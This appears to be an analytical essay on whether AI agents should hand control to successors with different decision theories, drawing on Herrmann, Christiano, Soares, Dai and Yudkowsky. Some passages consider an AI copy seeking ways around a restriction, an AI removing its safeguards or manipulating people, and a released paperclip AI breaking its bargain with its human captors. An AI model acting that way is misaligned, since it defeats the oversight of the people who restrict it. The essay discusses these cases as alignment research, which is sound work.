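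The parent must also remain able to use any control it takes back. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an essay about putting AI systems in charge of major decisions, advises against dismantling human institutions because these systems might later return control. A commenter replies that institutions can formally survive while the people in them lose their skills. Reviewing someone else's plan doesn't exercise the ability to make one, and people tend to delegate the hardest decisions first, the ones that taught them judgement. If the delegate does well, the loss stays hidden. A software parent that nobody alters wouldn't forget its skills in this way, but they could still become outdated if its copy changed the world.

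### Handing over only some decisions

A parent can also limit a handover by subject. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should let an AI system decide for her even though its values differ from hers. They weigh how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the problems and options it can access.

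The person has probabilities π over the possible states of the world and a utility function u. She isn't certain of the delegate's probabilities and utility function, which are P_ω and V_ω in state ω. The delegate picks whichever option has the highest expected utility according to P_ω and V_ω. She "values" the delegate if, in every decision problem, she expects its choice to be at least as good as any option she could pick herself.

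When the two share the same utilities, this condition is equivalent to total trust, a result that Herrmann and colleagues take from Dorst and colleagues (2021). Total trust means that, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

where E_π is the person's expectation and E is the delegate's. If she learns only that the delegate expects a project to earn at least $100, she must expect at least $100 too.

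Herrmann and colleagues then let the utilities differ. They prove that a person values the delegate if and only if, whenever she would strictly prefer one act to another after learning the delegate's beliefs and utilities, the delegate does too. If she would still prefer act a in a case where the delegate prefers b, the proof constructs two options that lead to a and b in that case and have the same result in every other. Delegating this choice would get her b, so she shouldn't delegate it. The theorem assumes that the delegate is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, and that the available acts are varied enough to construct such options.

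The standard is strict because it covers every problem. Herrmann and colleagues show how much it relaxes in a single context, using a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. A person thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Her delegate will say either 60% or 40%, but she believes it is so underconfident that 60% means certain rain and 40% means none. If the ticket costs 50 cents, she expects to break even by deciding for herself and to gain 25 cents by delegating, because the delegate will buy only when it is going to rain. At other prices, delegating is never worse than deciding for herself. Yet if the ticket costs 90 cents and the delegate says 60%, she would want to buy and the delegate would refuse. She can therefore delegate every bet on rain even though she knows she would sometimes overrule the delegate if she heard its opinion.

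### Accuracy, values and reach in worked cases

Herrmann and colleagues compare delegates before any particular problem arises by considering gambles that a delegate can accept or refuse. Their score is the expected cost of wrong decisions minus the expected gain from right ones, so lower is better. The score can favour bad bets because a win from an accepted gamble counts both as a gain and as a mistake avoided. For example, a gamble with equal chances of winning $3 and losing $4 loses 50 cents on average. Accepting it scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and refusing it scores 1.5, so accepting looks better. The figures below compare average payoffs directly, which avoids this problem.

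In one example, Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain −$5, $3 or $8. If she decides alone, she always opens it and averages $2. Bob can first rule out one amount the box doesn't contain. If he shared Alice's values, she would average $2.33 by letting him decide. But Bob is equally likely to value opening the box at $4 more than Alice does or at $3 less, so he sometimes opens a box she would want left closed or leaves one she would want opened. She then averages only $1.92. His accuracy gains her 33 cents, but his different values cost her 42 cents, so she should decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion, though they add up one of the totals in their score incorrectly.

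In another example, the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice would lose $12.50 on average by opening it, so she leaves it shut. Bob is more cautious about money than she is, but he can again rule out one amount, and he charges $50. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should hire him, but their own table of outcomes doesn't support this. Bob's choices earn her about $23 on average before the fee, so she would lose about $27 by hiring him, or about $2 if she paid only when he opened the box. The example would support their point that a delegate with different values can be worth paying if the fee were below $23.

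Reach matters most when the delegate has access to better problems. In Herrmann and colleagues' final example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can reach three boxes and Bob can reach those plus two better ones. If each is equally likely to meet any box within reach, Alice averages $0.67 and Bob $1.90. She should therefore hire him at any fee below $1.23, even though the fee means he wants something she doesn't. They add that a delegate trying to do as badly as possible for her would still be worth having if its worst option were better than her best. However, greater reach can also give a delegate access to much worse options.

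They also simulated a person who repeatedly chooses whether to delegate, using a standard learning method that favours the choice with higher payoffs so far while still trying the other. The simulated person settled on the better choice when payoffs didn't vary much. They regard this approach as less useful as the stakes rise.

### When the delegate uses a different decision theory

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility as in the statistician Leonard Savage's theory. Each option gives a payoff in each state of the world, and the chooser's probabilities for the states don't depend on which option she picks. In Newcomb's problem, if the states are "box B is full" and "box B is empty", taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each, so a delegate that wanted money and chose this way would always take both. In this framework, a copy that takes only box B must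 be modelled as wanting something other than money, so it counts as misaligned even if it has exactly its parent's goals.

The states could instead be "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". A delegate that thought the predictor was 99% likely to be right would then take one box. But a causal decision theorist would reject this description, because the contents of the boxes are already fixed. The dispute between the theories is then about which facts to treat as states.

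The idea of reach can cover one important case, in which the 99% accurate predictor will examine whichever agent faces the boxes. A causal parent thinks that a one-boxing successor chooses wrongly every time and gives up $1,000 by doing so. But the successor will find box B full far more often than the parent would, so the parent gains by delegating to it.

How much better a parent expects its successor's problems to be depends on the parent's own decision theory. If the predictor has already acted, an evidential parent expects building a one-boxer to improve the problems the successor faces, but a causal parent does not.

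The same dependence affects the multiplier m in the share model. The evidential copy gives distant agents 30 of its 100 units and expects 60 in return. Suppose it also earns 50 from nearby predictors who examine it. By the copy's calculation, 100 units become 180. A causal parent that expects nothing from the distant agents counts only 120. If both put the probability that the copy is faithful at 0.9, the share to hand over under the formula for logarithmic value is 78% by the copy's calculation and 40% by the parent's.

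A causal parent could hand over more if it barred the copy from distant trade. By the parent's calculation, the multiplier would rise from 1.2 to 1.5, and the best share to hand over would rise from 40% to 70%. With linear values and q = 0.8, the parent would hand over everything with the restriction, because 0.8 × 1.5 is above 1, and nothing without it, because 0.8 × 1.2 is below 1. But the copy would think the restriction wasted paperclips, so it would have a reason to look for ways around it.

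A causal parent also has to decide which problems to delegate before the predictor fills the boxes. If it waited until afterward, it would see that it could gain $1,000 by choosing for itself, and would keep the problems it had built the successor to handle.

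## Handing over compared with building an aligned agent directly

So far, the parent has already had goals and a decision theory, but people who build an AI system have to supply both. They could build an aligned agent, meaning one that reliably pursues what they want, give it a standard decision theory such as CDT, and let it choose a successor when it sees reason to. Or they could work out how an agent should make decisions before they build anything powerful. People who prefer the second approach doubt that an agent built the first way would correct its decision theory well enough or soon enough.

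### Leaving the choice to an aligned agent

In his 2018 discussion with Yudkowsky, Cohen said he was more than 99% confident of an "existential win" if people built an aligned, superintelligent causal decision theorist. He knew that this agent would soon stop using causal decision theory, but if it ceded power to another agent, he would trust that agent too.

Cohen concluded that researchers should spend less time on decision theory and more on problems that could stop them from building an aligned agent at all. One such problem is how to find the things people care about in an AI's model of the world, which may divide the world very differently from ours. Another is how to give an AI goals about the world and not just about its sensor readings.

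Suppose people have a probability a of making their agent aligned, and an aligned causal agent has a probability w of securing a good future. The plan then works with probability a × w. If a is 0.5 and w is 0.99, the plan works 49.5% of the time, and a perfect decision theory could raise that only to 50%. Raising a by just over half a percentage point would have the same effect. If w is 0.8, the plan works 40% of the time, and researchers would have to raise a from 0.5 to 0.625 to match the gain from a perfect decision theory. Cohen's advice therefore depends heavily on his 99% figure for w.

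Cohen supported that figure by arguing that the first powerful agent would prevent anyone from building a rival. He thought a better decision theory would add nothing once an agent could do that. But this treats preventing rivals as enough for success. An evidential decision theorist would say that such an agent could still waste much of what it controlled by refusing to trade with distant agents. Cohen's claim is more plausible about avoiding catastrophe than about making the best use of the future.

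### Judging acts by what people would think of them

Paul Christiano also thinks that people may be able to leave decision theory to an AI, but his proposal doesn't start the AI off with CDT. In *Indirect decision theory*, he first defines the utility of a possible world w:

U(w) = the value he would put on w after an idealised process of reflection

He would like a powerful AI to choose the act a that maximises E[U(w) | do(a)]. But someone would have to say what "do(a)" means and which probabilities to use, and the first of these is exactly what decision theorists disagree about. So he defines another function, this time on acts:

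U′(a) = the value he would put on a after an idealised process of reflection

The AI then maximises E[U′(a)], so its builder no longer has to define "if the AI did a". The AI estimates the verdict its builder would reach on a after reflection, which would include working out which decision theory is right. Until the AI knows that verdict, it weighs the possible verdicts by how probable it thinks they are.

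Suppose such an AI faces Newcomb's problem with the 99% accurate predictor. It thinks there is a 10% chance that its builder would end up accepting evidential reasoning and a 90% chance that he would end up accepting causal reasoning. One-boxing is $979,000 better than two-boxing under evidential reasoning and $1,000 worse under causal reasoning. Weighted by these probabilities, the advantage of one-boxing is 0.1 × $979,000 − 0.9 × $1,000, or $97,000. The AI therefore takes one box even though it thinks its builder would probably call that a mistake. It would do the same if the chance of his accepting evidential reasoning were anything above about 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the AI may add up the two verdicts in dollars, which is itself a view about how to choose, and the AI needs that view before its builder has done any reflecting.

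Christiano considers the worry that even after long reflection he might not understand what an act would lead to. He answers that his reflection only has to be as wise as the AI, because a consequence the AI can't anticipate won't affect its choice. Acts may also be easier to judge than possible worlds, because a possible world is enormous and he might have to become a very different person to evaluate one.

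Christiano is less confident about how the AI would work internally. A powerful system probably won't score every possible act and pick the best, since it also has to decide what to think about. Its designers may find it useful to organise all its parts around maximising the expected value of the world, and it isn't clear that the expected value of acts could play the same role. He calls this the best reason to study decision theory now, but he isn't convinced it rules out delegating the subject to an AI.

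### Whether trust in an agent extends to its successor

Garrabrant uses "Son of X" for whatever an agent X would turn itself into, and he finds such agents unsatisfying. To predict what will happen after X rewrites itself, you have to work out what X will build, which you probably understand much less well than X, and then what that agent will do. You will also have fewer philosophical reasons to like Son of X, since, he suggests, you would have given it its own name if you had good ones.

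One reply accepts all this but denies that building X is therefore a mistake. If we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble whether or not it does. The commenter admits that starting with a poor decision theory has some downside, but thinks other problems are much more urgent, such as keeping an AI aligned while it searches for solutions and generalises from limited data. In the commenter's view, those problems are more likely to kill everyone by default, and progress on decision theory wouldn't make them easier to solve.

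This reply treats trust as all or nothing. A firm may trust its accountant with the books and still not let her appoint her own auditor. A builder who thinks CDT goes wrong in Newcomb-like problems that began before the handover can predict a mistake that her aligned causal agent will make when it chooses a successor, and that choice affects every later one. The reply works for a builder who accepts CDT, because by her own standards she has no objection to Son-of-CDT.

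Garrabrant also argues that people may get a successor of this kind without planning to. A fully updateless agent would ignore even the results of its own calculations when choosing a policy. No agent can ignore all of them, since an agent is itself a calculation, but an agent with little computing power could choose the program it will run once it has more. Garrabrant points out that this already happens when an agent that can rewrite itself gains computing power. A builder who starts with a small agent and lets it grow has in effect let the small agent choose the large one's policy, and the result depends on the small agent's decision theory.

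Dai, who had proposed something similar in 2011, replied that someone must decide how long the small agent gets to think. With too little time, its probabilities may be so rough that it makes a terrible choice, but with too much, it learns facts it would have done better to ignore, such as other agents' commitments, and does worse in bargaining. When several groups are building agents, each gains by letting its own agent commit before the others, so they may all shorten the thinking time. Garrabrant hoped to prove that an agent given enough time would do well on problems far enough in the future, but he agreed that such a proof would not settle how much time to give it.

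### Flaws that more thinking does not remove

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an aligned agent using causal decision theory would pass on part of its flaw to a successor. An intelligent agent has reason to get better at pursuing its optimisation target, but by default it has no reason to replace that target. The target includes the agent's way of judging alternatives, so builders need to get that right as well as the agent's preferences.

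*Embedded Agency* contains a simpler example of a flaw that an agent can't correct by reasoning. An agent that wants only money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It first spends some time looking for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that the $5 is better, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Such a proof can exist, even though it seems obvious that it can't. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

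1. If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the $5.
2. P is then true. The agent does get $5, and the part about the $10 counts as true in logic because the agent doesn't take the $10. (An "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows.)
3. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent's own system of proof can establish this.
4. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof.

With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, so more time to think makes the error more likely. Agents that don't rely on proofs can have a similar problem. If an agent wrongly thinks that some act would turn out badly, it avoids the act and never gets the evidence that would correct that belief. If such an agent is left to improve its own decision theory, it will use the faulty theory to judge the changes.

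Soares and Fallenstein also deny that CDT is ready to use as a starting point. To apply it, someone has to pick a single event in a model of the world to represent the agent's act. In a real machine, many transistors produce the act, and some choices need so much computation that the machine might overheat. A model that leaves out the transistors may also leave out the overheating.

They also do not think testing can replace theory. They cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary program was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit. It would have done so in a simulation, but on real hardware it turned the tracks of its circuit board into a crude radio that amplified the signals of nearby computers.

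An indirect approach like Christiano's would still need some decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein grant that people could ask an AI to find out which theory they would want if they had more time. But people would first have to trust the AI to make that decision, and it isn't clear that anyone understands decision theory well enough even for this.

### A limited first system

Yudkowsky accepts part of Cohen's plan. He thinks the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle roughly the full range of problems people can, should have the limited job of stopping the next AGI from destroying the world. In his scenario, someone else might build that second AGI three months later without aligning it. He says people could plausibly get away with using CDT for this job, as long as the agent thought only about things near it in space, time and probability, wasn't superintelligent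 in every field, and couldn't freely modify itself.

These restrictions would keep the agent away from most of the problems in which CDT does badly, but they would also rule out the handover. An agent that can't freely modify itself shouldn't be free to build a successor either, because the successor might lack the restrictions. Yudkowsky's concession therefore supports building a CDT agent that never chooses its successor, so people would have to build the next system themselves.

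He thinks CDT is unsuitable for more ambitious projects such as coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI works out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and then acts on it. A CDT agent doing this would have no limits on what it thought about, and he argues that LDT agents could take nearly everything from it and its successors. He advises against trying this project with a first AGI, whatever its decision theory.

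Yudkowsky says that even people who plan to use CDT in a limited system should understand LDT, because they can use it to work out which restrictions the system needs. He compares this to choosing between sorting algorithms. A programmer may reasonably use mergesort because it is easier to debug than quicksort. But Yudkowsky would trust that choice far more from someone who understood quicksort than from someone who picked mergesort as the best method she could grasp, because someone who writes the most sophisticated program she can won't be able to debug it.

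The restrictions also have to last. Demski and colleagues point out that an AI must have no motive to remove its safeguards, either by modifying itself or by manipulating people. *Embedded Agency* describes a safeguard that could easily disappear. Suppose people can specify a large class of acts whose value the agent overestimates by no more than $10 on average. A "quantiliser" picks an act at random from the best-looking tenth of the class. At worst, all the overestimation is in that tenth, so the agent overestimates its chosen act by at most $10 ÷ 0.1 = $100 on average. An agent that always took the best-looking act would have no such protection. But a quantiliser has no special reason to build another quantiliser, so people who let it choose its successor could lose the safeguard at the first handover.

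### How much anyone could settle in advance

People have to find the right decision theory before they can install it from the start, and even updateless agents have embarrassing failures. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Slepnev, between a person and a UDT agent that can simulate her completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The person doesn't really understand UDT, but she has heard that it predicts well, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, its best reply, so it gets $1 and she gets $9, even though it is the better predictor.

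Agents that can simulate each other also risk settling into bad arrangements. An agent with a minute to think can first examine how the same game goes between agents that have only a few seconds, which makes a one-time game more like a repeated one. Repeated games have many stable outcomes, and some are terrible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, for example, each player might suspect the other of cooperating 1% of the time with anyone who does the same, and never with anyone else. A player who goes along with this gets 1.01 on average, and one who refuses gets 1. Both may therefore go along with it, even though each would get 2 if they always cooperated. One known remedy requires an idealised device that every player can consult. A more realistic version, which each player can compute alone, leaves players open to exploitation.

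Waiting for a finished theory also takes time. With a at 0.5 and w at 0.8, building an aligned causal agent has a 40% chance of working. Suppose a finished theory would raise w to 1, but waiting for it would give a careless rival a 25% chance of getting there first. Waiting would have only a 37.5% chance of working. It would be the better choice only if the chance of losing the race were below 20%.

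CDT and EDT both recommend some weird and inconsistent behaviour, which suggests to Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that people misunderstand something basic about decisions. MIRI, where Soares and Fallenstein wrote their paper, justifies its work on decision theory by this apparent confusion rather than by the need to install a finished theory. Bensinger says the main worry was never that people would wrongly believe in CDT and build it into an AI. He says it would be fine for good reasoning to arise in a machine by accident, provided the machine was safe and people could still see the properties that mattered for its alignment.

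By analogy, evolution produced humans who can reason about probabilities without understanding probability theory, and engineers might build an AI that can do so without understanding the theory themselves. They would then have trouble predicting which designs would be safe or finding the cause when something went wrong. Soares compares the theory they need to the law of gravity, whose discovery was nothing like designing a rocket, although a rocket designer is much better off knowing it.

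If this is the reason to study decision theory, the work could help both people who plan to let an aligned agent choose its successor and people who want to get the theory right at the start. One sceptic doubted that it would help with the first powerful systems at all, because UDT does nothing to explain AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The sceptic expected people to build the first powerful systems by similar methods, make them safe directly, and then use them to work on the theory before building anything much stronger. Another participant agreed about UDT but pointed out that causal decision theory, game theory and probability theory had a lot to do with how people built such programs.

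### Doing the philosophy first

Dai doesn't expect humans to settle decision theory definitively in the foreseeable future. As he explains in *On the purposes of decision theory research*, nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and any such definition might itself be flawed. Researchers can keep looking for mistakes, but they can't be sure they have found them all.

Dai would therefore have a powerful AI put its computing power into philosophy before anything else. Any theory people gave it, UDT included, might lead it to cooperate badly or be too slow to make the commitments it needed. He thinks it would be better to use superhuman amounts of computation to find such flaws than to act on the theory. To get an AI to do this well, people would have to understand what doing philosophy consists of, a subject he calls metaphilosophy. He compares this to factoring a large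 number, which is much easier if you look for a general method first.

A commenter asks how people who can't check that an AI is free of flaws could trust it to remove them. They might expect an exploitable AI to fix itself within a hundred years and hope that nobody exploits it before then, but they would need a reason to expect that it will. Dai's reason is a guess that the right metaphilosophy has a bigger "basin of attraction" than the right decision theory. An agent that starts with roughly the right way of doing philosophy would then be more likely to correct its remaining errors than one that starts with roughly the right decision theory. He thinks humans plausibly start close enough in philosophy, while our ways of making decisions don't seem to be leading us to the right theory.

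Yudkowsky had expressed doubts about this kind of plan in 2012. He didn't think it impossible for an AI to answer a philosophical question that its builders couldn't, but he thought it very unreliable for the builders to claim that some computation would give the right answer when they had no idea how to find it themselves. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows what procedure would answer them, not because they need more calculation than one person can manage. Anyone who had the procedure could probably run it with very little computing power. He asked his readers to imagine someone who claimed to have a program that would solve the problem of free will in a thousand years of processor time.

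This is a good objection to an AI that runs on an explicit account of philosophy, because nobody has one. It is weaker against another of Dai's proposals, in which the AI uses the minds of human philosophers as a black box. The builders then don't need to understand what philosophers do, and people can often follow a procedure they can't describe. But the AI would share whatever mistakes its philosophers couldn't correct, and philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem since 1969.

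It is also hard to tell whether an AI has done philosophy well. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, says the main difficulty is that people generally can't verify the answers, though he considers success reasonably likely. In an interview published by Forethought, a research organisation, he and Fin Moorhouse discussed training AIs to follow different rules for weighing evidence and seeing whether they reached the same conclusions. Moorhouse doubted that AIs could evaluate their own philosophy well enough for such schemes to work. Agreement would also be weak evidence if all the AIs had learned decision theory from the same books.

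In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai writes that a powerful AI with wrong philosophical ideas would probably cause waste on an astronomical scale. He is less worried that it would settle on CDT than that it would make a subtler error, such as spending too long simulating another agent, which would give that agent a reason to commit itself to accepting only deals in its own favour. An AI that puts philosophy first therefore runs a risk while it is still thinking and others can commit themselves. In a 2026 Forethought interview, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai was still discussing whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future.

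There may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct decision theory for intelligent agents to converge on. One commenter argues that people would then have to decide which methods they endorse before delegating to anything smarter than themselves, because they could not settle that choice with any amount of computation.

### What copying an agent shares with aligning one

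*Embedded Agency* treats these plans as versions of one problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call robust delegation. An agent wants to make a more intelligent agent that will reliably pursue its goals. The maker might be a person building an AI, an AI building a successor, or an agent whose successor is its own more intelligent future self. The maker has all the power in one sense, because it decides what to make, but in another sense the successor does, because it will be far more intelligent.

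Even a successor that wants to help may not know how. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve the toddler's goals. The toddler may want things that make no sense to the adult, and the adult can make the toddler seem to want almost anything by asking questions in a certain way.

A parent that copies itself mostly avoids the difficulty of specifying its goals, because it can duplicate whatever makes it want paperclips. People have to put their goals into a machine that starts without them, and they can't write those goals out in full. Small errors in the description matter more as the machine gets better at its job. A basketball coach who picks players by height will get some good ones, but the very tallest probably won't play as well as their height suggests. Similarly, an AI that searches hard for whatever scores best on an imperfect description of people's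 goals will tend to find options that are worse than their scores suggest.

A copy keeps its parent's goals, so handing over to one can't correct goals that are wrong. Suppose people wanted a flourishing world but accidentally built a parent that wants only paperclips. It hands its resources to a copy with a better decision theory. The copy is loyal, gets good terms from everyone and deserves the parent's trust, so all four premises of the argument for handing over are true. Yet the people are worse off, because the copy is better at turning their world into paperclips. They can benefit from a handover only if they have already aligned the parent.

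Some people hope that a good decision theory would make even a misaligned agent treat others well, because LDT agents cooperate with one another. Nate Soares argues that this misunderstands LDT. He imagines a being, Omicron, who puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another whatever she expects the agent to do. An LDT agent takes both boxes. It would also defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, if that were the only opponent it ever expected to meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem only because the prediction depends on its choice. With the same amounts of money, taking one box has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

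Soares applies this to people who have locked up a paperclip-making AI and offer to release it in return for half the universe. Suppose they can't really understand its mind but guess there is a 50% chance it will keep the bargain. Releasing it would give them a quarter of the universe on average, more than they expect from the next AI, so they let it out. But they would have let it out whether or not it was going to keep its word, so it gains nothing by giving them their half and gets twice as many paperclips if it doesn't. The bargain works only if people can tell whether an AI will keep its word. Soares thinks that people who understood minds that well could probably build an aligned AI instead and would have no need to bargain.

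Settling the decision theory first doesn't replace alignment, and could make a failure of alignment worse. Soares expects LDT agents to refuse to give in to threats, which would make a misaligned one harder to control. Builders who doubted they could align their agent might even prefer to leave it with CDT, if they were confident that only they could exploit its weaknesses.

The table lists what has to go right under each plan.

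| | An aligned agent chooses its successor | People settle the decision theory first | The agent does philosophy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The agent wants what its builders want, and its successors go on wanting it | The same, since a decision theory supplies no goals | The agent wants to find good answers and to use them for its builders |
| Decision theory | Good enough to choose a good successor | Correct, complete and possible for a real machine to run | Good enough to prevent disaster while the agent is thinking |
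| Timing | The handover comes before the predictions and threats that matter | The theory is ready before a careless rival builds a powerful agent | The agent finishes before it has to make irreversible choices |
| Other parties | Nobody uses the parent's original code to exploit the successor | The theory can cope with threats and with races to commit | Nobody gains by committing while the agent is still thinking |
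| Checking | The builders have good reason to trust a choice of successor they can't foresee | The builders can tell that no serious flaw remains | The builders can tell good philosophy from merely persuasive philosophy |
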